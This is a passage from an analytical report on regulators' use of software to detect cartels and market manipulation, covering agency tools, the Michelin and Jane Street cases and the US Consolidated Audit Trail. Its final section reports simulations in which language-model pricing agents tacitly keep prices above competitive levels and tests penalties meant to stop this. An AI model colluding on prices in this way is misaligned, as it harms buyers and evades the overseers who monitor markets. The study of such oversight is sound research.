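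A named case is stronger evidence than a claim that a tool covers a wider range of conduct, because the agency's file should show what started the case. Even so, a tool may contribute to a sanction without having found the cartel, as with BRAVA. A claim of wider coverage is harder to assess because an agency can examine more markets without finding more violations.

The survey covers many agencies every year, so its editions can be compared. Agencies also write notes for the OECD, so the editors overstate when they call the survey the only account written by the agencies themselves. The fourth edition, *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* (Schrepel and Groza, 2025), listed three main challenges: secure cloud computing, explaining what the tools do, and improving how people and software work together. A year later, the main obstacle was access to data and the agreements needed to obtain it.

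That fits the CMA's experience of having to negotiate with one government department at a time. Still, some of the change may be because different agencies replied. Agencies that want lawmakers to give them more data also have a reason to name data as the obstacle.

Stanford Computational Antitrust's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026) also reports that agencies now use language models in case work as well as for general office tasks, and that they have begun to run their own experiments on algorithmic collusion. France and Canada had already described language models for searching and summarising case material in 2025.

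### Published error rates

In the fifth edition, some agencies give figures for precision, recall and false positives, which earlier editions almost never included. Outsiders can now ask how an agency obtained a figure, which they couldn't do when agencies only called a tool successful.

As with the tests on proven cartels, a tool's precision falls where violations are rarer than in the test, and its recall may be lower for kinds of cartel that nobody has caught.

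An agency can measure recall much more reliably for a document-search tool than for a market screen, because staff can usually tell whether a rejected document is relevant by reading it, while reading a tender seldom reveals a secret agreement. Suppose a tool searches 100,000 seized emails and marks 5,000, of which 2,000 turn out to be relevant. Its precision is 40%. Staff then read a random 1,000 of the 95,000 unmarked emails and find five relevant ones, which suggests that the tool missed about 475. Its recall is therefore about 81%. With only five misses in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 93%, but reading more emails would narrow the range.

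A recall of 81% could therefore be a solid result for an email search but a very uncertain one for a cartel screen. An agency that publishes such a figure should at least describe the task, the test cases and what share of those cases were violations. For a cartel screen, it should also say whether it held back whole cartels from training or only some of their tenders.

Other performance figures are less useful. *Computational Antitrust*, the survey team's own *Network Law Review* analysis of the fourth edition, reports that Pakistan's Market Intelligence Unit identified 162 potential cases and had an "operational efficiency rate" of 92%. Neither number shows how often the unit was right, because a potential case is closer to an alert than to a proven violation, and an efficiency rate does not measure accuracy.

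### What may enter a model, and who builds it

Competition case files contain trade secrets, seized emails and sometimes the names of informants. An official who pastes such a file into a commercial chatbot could be sending it to an outside company. According to Schrepel and Ribera Martinez, no dedicated legal regime covers this, so some agencies have begun to write their own rules on what staff may put into a model. What the rules allow varies by agency.

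Agencies also differ in how much they build their own tools. In the fourth edition, Poland and Singapore mentioned OpenAI's GPT-4, while Austria, Italy and Luxembourg were developing custom language models. Canada was building a secure platform called COMPASS, partly to avoid the limits of outside models. GCR (2025), a competition-law news service, notes that agencies rely on technology from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and that they are concerned about whether using AI in an investigation is procedurally lawful.

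Buying a model saves work, but the supplier may change or withdraw it during a case that lasts years. The agency might then be unable to reproduce a result that a defendant challenges. Building a model reduces this dependence but requires staff that many agencies lack. Canada's digital enforcement branch had 55 people at the time of the fourth edition, while Austria's unit for forensics, data analysis and AI had four IT experts and planned to add two data scientists. McCann FitzGerald reports that in January 2026 the EU began co-funding a training project for 15 national authorities to narrow such gaps.

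### Collecting prices from the web

Chile's agency monitors more than 80,000 products for unusual prices. Its software collects prices from websites and stores them by day. Colombia's system, SABUESO, does the same for flights and large supermarket chains, including Éxito and Jumbo. These agencies do not need the sellers' cooperation, and they can build a price history before they suspect anyone.

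The next step is to look for price changes that need an explanation. Pakistan's Regional Price Dashboard uses a general-to-specific method to find structural breaks. The method starts with a model in which the price could shift at many dates, then removes the shifts that the data do not support. If milk cost about 1.00 a litre until March and about 1.15 afterwards, only the March shift would remain. An analyst would still have to find out whether farmers had raised their prices.

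If Chile's agency tested every product once a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would get 80 false alerts a day, or more than 29,000 a year. The agency would probably have to group alerts by seller or product type before anyone could review them.

Websites show asking prices, which may differ from what buyers pay. In Anthropic's office market, a tool that collected only asking prices would have recorded about $75 for the bike that sold for $65. If AI agents negotiate most prices individually, a regulator will need transaction records from the marketplace.

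### Tracing links between firms

Rival bidders sometimes have connections that can't be seen in any single tender. Spain's competition authority maps the relationships between firms, bids and individuals, and one of its systems includes a graph neural network, a type of model that can learn from these relationships.

In a typical network of this kind, each firm starts with numbers describing it, such as its size and how often it wins. The network updates each firm's numbers using those of the firms linked to it, then repeats this. After two rounds, a firm's numbers also reflect firms two links away. Suppose builders A and B have no director in common, but each shares one with a third company, C. A search for direct links between A and B would find nothing, but the network could account for their connection through C. Whether it treated that connection as suspicious would depend on its training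 examples.

The Spanish system combines this network with other models and gives reasons for its results. BRAVA uses two methods, LIME and SHAP, to estimate which inputs contributed most to a score. LIME makes small changes to the inputs and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The result might show that a score was high because two firms shared a director. It would not show whether the director had told either firm about the other's bids, and companies in the same corporate group often share directors openly. *Computational Antitrust* warns that such explanations may be "performative", meaning that they rationalise a score after the fact without giving its real cause.

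Catalonia's competition authority has trained a neural network called ERICCA on cartel data from Switzerland, Italy and Japan. The foreign data makes up for a shortage of local cases, but accuracy varied widely between markets in tests on proven cartels. ERICCA would need testing on Catalan tenders before anyone could rely on its scores there.

### Searching case files

France's authority has a database of more than 6,200 documents going back to 1988, and its staff can query a case database in ordinary language. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the passages most relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer based on them. If the search misses an important decision, the answer may read well and still be wrong, so staff need to check the sources.

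Greece's authority built a tool for emails that it seizes in unannounced inspections, known as dawn raids.

1. The software extracts the details of each message, such as its sender and recipients, and stores them in a database.
2. A set of rules links the emails to the companies under investigation.
3. The tool looks for direct emails between those companies and gives each match a score for how certain it is.

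This task is narrower than deciding whether an email is incriminating, and an investigator can check a match by opening the message. Rivals may have lawful reasons to write to each other, for example if one supplies the other.

Lithuania's authority tested a more ambitious platform that looks for unusual patterns of communication. McCann FitzGerald reports that the platform finished one evidence search in a week instead of the usual several months, but that the overall results were "mixed, but promising". The time saved is easy to measure, but it is much less useful if the platform misses the message that proves the cartel.

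### When a screen can justify a raid

An agency may have to persuade a court that its software gave it good reason to investigate. The EU's General Court considered such a case on 9 July 2025, after the tyre maker Michelin challenged a dawn raid. The European Commission suspected that tyre makers had used public statements to signal their future prices to one another. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* describes how the Commission came to suspect this.

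1. It obtained hundreds of thousands of transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors and analysts.
2. It searched them for 100 two-word terms related to strategic decisions and 400 meant to find statements about competitors' behaviour. The tyre sector had a high number of suspicious statements.
3. Staff then read the main tyre makers' calls, including some that the search had not flagged, and found remarks such as "we want to send a signal".

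McCann FitzGerald calls the automated step AI, but searching for set pairs of words is much simpler than what most people now mean by that. Michelin objected that this step was arbitrary and, Ashurst reports, argued that nothing ruled out a similar concentration of suspicious terms in other sectors. This is a reasonable statistical point, because a high count means little without a comparison. The Court nevertheless upheld most of the inspection order. In McCann FitzGerald's reading, the method was legitimate because it combined the automated search with human review, so the judgment does not establish that a word count alone could justify a raid.

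The Commission needed "sufficiently serious" indications of an infringement. According to a digest from the Court of Justice of the European Union, these do not have to prove anything. Judges consider them together, and the Commission's interpretation only has to be plausible, even if there are others. Michelin pointed out that its managers had been answering analysts' questions and had a duty to inform investors. The Court accepted that this might be so, but ruled that the Commission could still check its suspicion.

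The Court sided with Michelin on the period before 16 January 2019 and annulled that part of the order, so the Commission cannot use evidence it seized about that period, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). The Commission had relied on later calls to support its suspicions about those years, although it had also searched the earlier calls and found no relevant evidence. An authority that screens a long period may therefore weaken its case for searching the years in which the screen finds nothing. Those years could still include collusion, particularly if the screen has low recall.

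The judgment only weakly supports letting software impose a hold. The Court did not decide whether the tyre makers had colluded, and Michelin was still presumed innocent. The Court allowed the Commission to act first and face full judicial review later, much as an automated freeze would. But Michelin could go on selling tyres after the raid, while a seller whose account is frozen loses business before anyone has reviewed the evidence.

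### Monitoring markets and helping staff

May (2026), in *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, divides agencies' uses of AI into gathering intelligence and making internal work more efficient. An algorithm that monitors AI agents would belong mainly to the first group, but many of the reported tools belong to the second.

| Tool | What it examines | When it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's price monitor | More than 80,000 products | Daily |
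| Colombia's BÚHO | News headlines | Continuously, with weekly notices to staff |
| Colombia's INSPECTOR | Planned regulations from 64 public bodies | Continuously, with daily alerts |
| European Commission's word search | Earnings calls | Before an investigation |
| Greece's email tool | Seized emails | After a dawn raid |
| France's question-answering system | Case database | When staff ask a question |

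Of these six, only Chile's price monitor regularly observes what sellers charge. BÚHO depends on journalists noticing something first, and INSPECTOR follows governments. Groza's *Leveraging Computational Tools in Antitrust Enforcement* lists other tools that are even further from market monitoring, including virtual data rooms in Hungary and workflow software in Malawi and Malaysia. These may free investigators to work on more cases, but they would not detect a new cartel.

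The monitoring tools are also slow compared with agent markets. An agent market that closed a thousand deals a second would complete more than 86 million between daily price checks. Daily checks could still reveal a price that stayed too high for months, as cartel prices often do, but they would miss a manipulation that began and ended within a minute.

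## Automated surveillance of financial markets

On stock exchanges, programs already trade with each other in fractions of a second, and regulators' software checks their orders for manipulation. This makes finance the closest working precedent for automated oversight of AI agents. The precedent is imperfect because trading programs mostly send short, standard messages, while the agents in Anthropic's office market haggled in ordinary English.

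### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Some shares traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Two federal regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares and share options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They took nearly five months to publish a full account, partly because the order records were spread across many exchanges and brokers.

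The SEC responded by ordering the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT is a single database of orders in US shares and listed options. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The first contractor fell behind, and a FINRA subsidiary replaced it in 2019. Brokers started reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

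Each record describes one event in an order's history, such as its arrival at a broker, its transfer to an exchange, a change, a cancellation or a trade. It gives the security, the price, the number of shares, whether the order was to buy or sell, the time, the firm involved and a code that identifies the customer. The system links these records, so an investigator can follow an order from the customer to the final trade, even if it passed through several firms.

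The recorded sequence of events is only as reliable as the clocks used to timestamp them. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official US time, but brokers are allowed 50 milliseconds, 500 times as much. If one broker's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's runs 50 milliseconds slow, two events 80 milliseconds apart can appear in the wrong order. The exchanges' timestamps are therefore better for establishing which event came first.

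The SEC proposed real-time reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), but settled for a deadline of 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The CAT helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but it cannot stop a trade in progress. It also leaves out futures. According to regulators, the 2010 crash began with a large sale of stock-index futures, so even a fully working CAT would not have recorded the orders that started it.

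When the SEC approved the plan, it expected about 58 billion records a day. FINRA's algorithms now review hundreds of billions of market events daily, Cook writes in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*. At 300 billion, that would be nearly 13 million events a second over the 6.5-hour trading day. An agent market that closed a thousand deals a second and logged a hundred messages per deal would produce fewer than 9 billion records in 24 hours. Storing and linking them should be feasible, though searching a hundred messages of free text would be harder than searching a hundred standard order messages.

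### Disputes over cost and personal data

By 2025 the CAT's annual budget had reached about $250 million, most of it for cloud computing. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split each trade's share of the CAT's costs equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange. FINRA would pay the exchange's part for off-exchange trades. But the exchanges and FINRA could pass their part on to brokers, who could end up paying the full amount.

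A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the funding formula, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The court held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their entire share of the costs on to brokers, and that it had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling concerned funding and left the duty to report orders in place.

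Personal data caused a separate dispute. The original rule would have put customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers into one database, and brokers worried that a single break-in could expose millions of investors. In 2020 the SEC let brokers leave out Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In 2025 it also exempted them from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individuals who have a US taxpayer number. In a 2024 lawsuit in Texas, some investors made the broader argument that the government needs a warrant to collect records of everyone's trades.

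Investigators can link orders without seeing names, because the customer code shows when two orders at different brokers came from the same person. An investigator with grounds for suspicion can then ask either broker who that person is. A regulator of AI agents could do the same by giving each owner one code across all marketplaces and storing the names elsewhere. The code would have to belong to the owner and not the agent, since an owner could otherwise hide a scheme by spreading it over many agents.

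### How an alert about layering develops

Layering is a form of manipulation in which a trader places several large orders without meaning to trade on them. The orders create a false impression of demand or supply. Once another trader has reacted, the manipulator trades on the opposite side and cancels the large orders.

In an invented example, trader X would like to sell 500 shares at $10.02 each. The highest price any buyer offers is $10.00, and buyers want 1,500 shares in total.

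| Seconds after 10:00 | Event | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | X offers to sell | 500 | $10.02 |
| 0.200 | X bids to buy | 5,000 | $9.99 |
| 0.210 | X bids to buy | 5,000 | $9.98 |
| 0.220 | X bids to buy | 5,000 | $9.97 |
| 0.900 | Another firm buys X's shares | 500 | $10.02 |
| 0.950 | X cancels all three bids | 15,000 | |

X's bids raise the visible demand from 1,500 shares to 16,500. The other firm's program therefore predicts that the price is about to rise and pays $10.02. X runs little risk of having to buy 15,000 shares, because the bids at $10.00 would trade first. The scheme earns only $10 more than an honest sale at $10.00, so it is worthwhile only if X repeats it many times.

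An alert about X would develop roughly as follows.

1. The brokers and exchanges report the events by the next morning, and the CAT links them to X's customer code.
2. Software searches for the pattern. It might look for traders who cancel at least ten times as many shares as they trade on the other side, within a second of the trade, on many occasions. X's ratio is 30 to 1, and the cancellation came 50 milliseconds after the sale.
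3. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation. A market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, may also cancel its bids after a sale because it thinks the price is moving. But it would normally replace them at new prices, and X did not.
4. If the suspicion survives, FINRA investigates. It can discipline a broker that belongs to it. If X is a hedge fund, which FINRA does not regulate, it refers the matter to the SEC.

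Pooling the data matters most at the second step. X could send the sell order to one exchange and the bids to another, through different brokers. The first exchange would then record an ordinary sale, and the second would record some cancelled bids, which are very common. FINRA can link the two because, as Cook explains, it monitors trading across markets for 26 self-regulatory organisations that operate 35 exchanges.

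With so many events, even an extremely accurate program would keep analysts busy with false alerts. If the software raised one for every billion events, 300 billion events a day would produce 300. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 100 hours, or the full working day of about 13 analysts.

Cook's article does not give the number of alerts, the share that are justified or the share of manipulation that the algorithms detect. Its main performance figures are about office work, such as the share of FINRA's staff who use an internal chat tool each week (about 40%). The latest Stanford survey showed that some competition agencies have begun to publish error rates for their tools. Without similar figures from FINRA, outsiders can judge the size of its system but not its accuracy.

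Brokers have started to automate their own part of this work. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes AI agents that FINRA's members are beginning to explore, including some that execute trades and others that monitor trading or review alerts for signs of manipulation. Ruppert warns that an agent's reasoning over many steps can be hard to trace. The CAT would preserve every order a trading agent sent, but to learn why it sent them, investigators would need its instructions and internal logs, which only the broker or its supplier may have. Even those might not show any intent to deceive if the agent had learned layering by trial and error, as some pricing algorithms learned to collude.

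### What regulators said in 2026 about their own AI

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency was using AI, automation and other surveillance systems that it was still building. The agency has a strong reason to automate: FedScoop reports that, according to a Democratic member of Congress, its staff had shrunk by 20% since the end of fiscal 2024. Selig said the CFTC was running more efficiently than ever. He discussed the agency's AI work again in October, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

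In an interview published as *The US Is Using AI to Hunt Down Insider Trading on Polymarket*, Selig said that AI analysis of trading data can suggest where to investigate or when to send a trader a subpoena. On this description, a person still decides whether to act on an alert. The CFTC uses its own systems, Nasdaq's SMARTS software to detect market abuse, and Chainalysis to trace cryptocurrency payments. It declined to give more examples.

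The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is considering AI agents for a later stage of the work, reviewing cases. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* summarises a draft speech from October 2026 by the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi. The agents could combine firms' reports with other intelligence and point out gaps to staff. Human specialists would still judge whether AI had manipulated a market. The draft gives no timetable. Like Spain's planned ATENEA agent, these agents might miss an innocent explanation that an experienced analyst would spot.

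Rathi also said that trading increasingly happens around the clock, at weekends and on decentralised platforms, and that a threat may begin outside the FCA's legal reach but still harm a market it supervises. Better software would not solve this problem. The FCA may be unable to demand the records that would explain such a threat.

In the European Union, brokers and trading venues do much of the first screening, because the law requires them to report suspicious orders to national authorities. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates those authorities. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026), which covers ESMA and the US National Futures Association among others, reports that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications. Monitoring exposures means tracking how much firms stand to lose if prices move, which can reveal a dangerous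 build-up of similar bets even when nobody has broken a rule.

In European transaction reports, firms must identify any algorithm that makes the investment decision or carries out the trade. An investigator can then collect all the trades that one algorithm made, which would be especially useful for monitoring AI agents. However, each firm assigns its own identifiers, so two firms that license the same model may report it under different names.

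### The Bank of England on trading agents

The Bank of England worries less about manipulation by a single agent than about harm that arises when no agent misbehaves. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warns that trading agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. Regulators would have to ask both whether each firm uses its models properly and whether the whole system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour.

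Trading agents that run on one model can be dangerous because they may all sell at once. In a hypothetical market, a hundred funds each hold $10 million of the same shares, and each fund's agent sells everything once the price has fallen by a set percentage. If these triggers are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, a 2% fall sets off about 20 agents, which sell $200 million of shares. If the agents all run on one model and have settled on a 2% trigger, the same fall sets off all hundred, and they sell $1 billion. A regulator who audited the agents one at a time could miss the danger, because each agent's rule is a sensible way to limit losses.

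A screen for manipulation would also help little here, since nobody has deceived anyone or colluded. A regulator would need to know in advance how many agents share a model, or how they would respond to the same news. It could collect this information by registering models or running test inputs, but could not find it in past orders until the crisis had begun.

The Bank of England is also concerned about collusion. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, raised both concerns in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech on how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he said that a trading algorithm built to maximise profit without constraints might collude, or might learn that it can profit by making an outside shock worse. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market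 stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, which is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much.

These warnings are still about the future. Breeden cites evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she adds that this could change quickly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October. Of the financial firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so an agent in these figures may well have been answering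 customers or checking documents rather than trading.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee's assessment also covers agents that move people's deposits and investments. If many of these agents moved money out of a bank at the same time, the bank and its regulator would have less time to react, even if every agent had done what its owner wanted.

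To study such behaviour before it appears in real markets, the Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their Project Logos puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests will focus on herding, in which traders copy one another or react in the same way. The Bank described this work to Parliament partly to rebut a committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden says the researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Regulators can set rules for design, so this would be more useful to them than a general finding that herding can happen.

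### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Breeden suggests that the research could also examine whether markets with AI agents need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. Circuit breakers pause trading for everyone when prices move too far, while kill switches cut off one firm or program. Breeden does not propose a design, but existing markets offer a good deal of experience with both.

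During the steepest part of the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover. Today the whole US stock market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the session. If the fall reaches 20%, trading ends for the day. Individual shares also have price limits based on their average price over the previous five minutes.

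A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, so a false alarm inconveniences all traders for a few minutes. This avoids the main problem with freezing a suspect's account, which is that the suspect may be innocent. But pauses can also cause harm. On 24 August 2015, limits on individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 pauses. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which are hard to price while the shares they hold are not trading.

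In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night, four days after it started. One likely cause is that investors rushed to sell before the market could close, which drove prices towards the threshold. AI agents that knew the thresholds could sell faster than people, particularly if they had all learned from the same market history.

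Advocates of kill switches usually cite the collapse of Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight's staff did not know which program to turn off. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. European rules now require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

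A switch of this kind works well when one firm's software fails and the rest of the market is healthy. A fault in a widely used model would be harder to handle. If agents running on that model had placed 60% of buy orders, cutting them off would remove most buy orders just as others were trying to sell. A regulator might do less damage by limiting how fast the agents can sell and letting their buy orders stand. Regulators could use simulations to compare the two approaches before a crisis.

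### Jane Street and the Indian index options

Layering on two stock exchanges is hard to detect without pooled data. A strategy that uses several kinds of market at once is even harder to judge, as the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) found with the US trading firm Jane Street. In an interim order of 3 July 2025, SEBI accused the firm of manipulating share indices, barred it from trading and ordered it to hand over about ₹48.4 billion ($570 million) in allegedly unlawful gains.

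SEBI's main example was 17 January 2024, when options on an index of bank shares were about to expire.

1. In the morning, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth about ₹43.7 billion. According to SEBI, this pushed the index up.
2. While the index was higher, the firm used options to build a bet on a fall. The bet was equivalent to ₹321 billion of shares, more than seven times what it had bought.
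3. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, which SEBI said pushed the index down.
4. It lost about ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made about ₹7.3 billion on the options.

Viewed separately, Jane Street's trading records would have shown a losing day in shares and a profitable bet on options. The pattern is suspicious only when an investigator combines the two and notices that the firm made roughly twelve times as much on the options as it lost on the shares.

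Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trading as index arbitrage. When options imply a higher index than the shares do, a trader can buy the shares, bet against the index through options and profit as the gap closes. This is lawful and tends to bring the two prices together. SEBI answered that the two sides of an arbitrage should be about the same size, and that Jane Street's options bet was far too large for the shares it bought. This is a strong argument against pure arbitrage, though a firm could combine a modest arbitrage with a large bet that it honestly expected to win.

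SEBI began looking into the trades in April 2024 after press reports about a New York lawsuit, not as a result of routine surveillance. In the lawsuit, Jane Street accused former employees of taking a valuable trading strategy, which turned out to involve Indian options, to a rival, Millennium. SEBI then asked the National Stock Exchange of India to examine the trades, and the exchange sent Jane Street a warning in February 2025. SEBI said that the firm continued such trades in May.

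Once SEBI knew where to look, it could reconstruct the trading almost minute by minute from the data, and its order identified 21 suspicious days. Those days went back to 2023, but no alert had led anyone to intervene at the time. SEBI's chairman later called the affair basically a surveillance issue and promised better monitoring.

Later events make even this conclusion less certain. Jane Street put the disputed money in escrow, and SEBI lifted the trading ban within three weeks of imposing it. In September 2025 the firm appealed, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence. It said these included earlier reviews by the exchange and by SEBI's own surveillance department that had found no manipulation. If SEBI is right about the trades, the reviewers missed a large manipulation even though they knew which firm to examine, but if Jane Street is right, the reviews were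 correct and the interim order was a false alarm. Because an interim order rests on preliminary findings, the case does not prove that the surveillance system succeeded or failed.

SEBI at least had authority over all the markets involved. In the United States, the SEC oversees shares and options on share indices, while the CFTC oversees index futures. The CAT covers only the SEC's markets, so an investigator would have to match its customer codes with separate futures records. AI agents could make such strategies more common, because one agent can trade shares, futures, prediction market contracts and cryptocurrency for the same owner, and each market may have a different regulator.

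### Manipulation that nobody reported

The flash crash also shows how long manipulation can go unnoticed in a well-recorded market. The regulators' 2010 account focused on a fund manager's large automated sale of futures and did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with layering the same futures contract. According to the CFTC, his orders at times made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

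The exchange had Sarao's order messages all along. The case began after an outside trader studied the day's order data, noticed the pattern and reported it to the CFTC. As with Jane Street, the records were complete enough to support an accusation, but the lead came from outside the surveillance system.

Two famous cases are weak evidence of how often surveillance fails, since cases become famous partly because something went wrong. In 2014, Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš used prosecuted cases to model both how manipulators behave and how likely the authorities are to catch them. They estimated that traders manipulated about 1% of closing share prices and that authorities detected and prosecuted only a small fraction of this manipulation. Like the tests of screens on proven cartels, the estimate may not hold for kinds of manipulation that nobody has caught. It also covers only closing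 prices and predates the CAT.

A regulator could measure part of its recall by planting test cases. Staff would insert invented episodes of layering into copies of real order data, without telling the analysts, and count how many the software and the analysts caught. If they planted 200 episodes and the system caught 150, its recall for that kind of layering would be about 75%. They could then vary the episodes by spreading the orders over more accounts, slowing down the cancellations or moving one side of the trade to another market, and see how quickly recall fell. The test would be cheap compared with running the CAT and would put no real trader under suspicion, but it would cover only the schemes that the staff had thought of.

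## Overseers in simulated markets of AI agents

Regulators monitor trading programs every day, but the only direct tests of overseers on AI agents come from simulated markets, where researchers can run the same market with and without an overseer and compare the results.

### How the experiments began

The Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 simulations learned to collude only after long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that language models also keep prices above the competitive level, without any training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment and tests ways to prevent such collusion.

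Two agents running on GPT-4 sold similar products for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written the round before, then set a new price. The agents could not message each other and did not know the demand formula. Each unit cost 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92.

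Fish and colleagues ran this market 21 times with each of two prompts. The cautious prompt instructed agents not to undermine profitability. The exploratory prompt encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, but prices were above the competitive level with both, and much higher with the cautious one. Several later experiments use the same market, so their prices are easy to compare.

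### A penalty inside the learning rule

Chica and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tested an early intervention on Q-learning platforms that charge both buyers and sellers, as many online marketplaces do. They subtracted a penalty from the reward that each platform's program learned from:

penalty = ρ × [(price to buyers − average price to buyers) + (price to sellers − average price to sellers)]

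A negative difference counts as zero, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if ρ is 2 and both platforms charge sellers the same, but one charges buyers 10 and the other charges them 8, the average price to buyers is 9. The platform charging 10 loses 2, and the one charging 8 loses nothing.

Idowu and colleagues report that the collusion index was above 0.7 without the penalty in the two cases they tested, and that it fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

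This rule compares the platforms only with each other, so it does not need an estimate of the competitive price. But two platforms that both charge 10 pay no penalty, however excessive that price is. The rule seems to work by making it expensive to be the first to raise a price. It would also penalise a platform that charged more because its service was better, and a regulator could apply it only by changing the firms' own software.

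### Charging expected damages

Garra's regulator works from outside the agents. It has access to every seller's prices and sales, as well as the competitive and monopoly prices, but it can only reduce the profit each seller receives. Garra tested it on two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, with seven runs for each prompt.

The penalty follows an idea from a 2005 model by Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price. Garra's regulator calculates the damages in four steps.

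1. It measures where the average price lies between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1). A price of 1.70 is about halfway, at 0.5.
2. It sets a probability of detection. This starts at 0.02, and the regulator adds 0.8 times the amount by which the average position over 25 rounds exceeds 0.2. It also adds half of any rise since the last round. The probability cannot exceed 1, and it is zero for the first 24 rounds.
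3. It multiplies the amount by which each seller's price exceeds the competitive price by the number of units sold. It adds 15% of the result to a running total of damages, after first reducing the old total by 10%.
4. It multiplies the total by the probability of detection and subtracts the result from the seller's profit.

The sellers did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profit. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear evidence that they had recognised a regulator. In a separate version, Garra left profits alone and only added to the prompt a warning that a regulator was monitoring the market.

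| Cautious prompt | Average price | Position between competitive and monopoly price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

Garra uses the middle column as a collusion index, but it measures prices, while the usual index measures profits. If both sellers charged 1.73, the usual index would be about 0.78, so 0.57 understates how close the unregulated sellers were to monopoly profits. With the exploratory prompt, prices averaged slightly below the competitive level in all three versions.

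Garra calls these effects exploratory, which is fair with seven runs each. The main statistical tests also compare the two prompts with each other, not regulated sellers with unregulated ones. The difference between the prompts is no longer significant under the regulator, but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

The penalty formula also has a weakness. The next table shows what each seller would earn per round, under Garra's formulas, if both held the same price for a long time.

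| Price | Profit before penalty | Probability of detection | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 0.02 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 26.9 |
| 1.73 | 31.2 | 0.31 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 0.66 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The penalty makes the monopoly price a bad choice, but at a price of 1.65 both sellers would still earn about 20% more than under competition. The DeepSeek agents did not settle at that price, but sellers better at seeking profit might. The experiment therefore shows how one model reacted to the penalty, not that the penalty makes collusion unprofitable.

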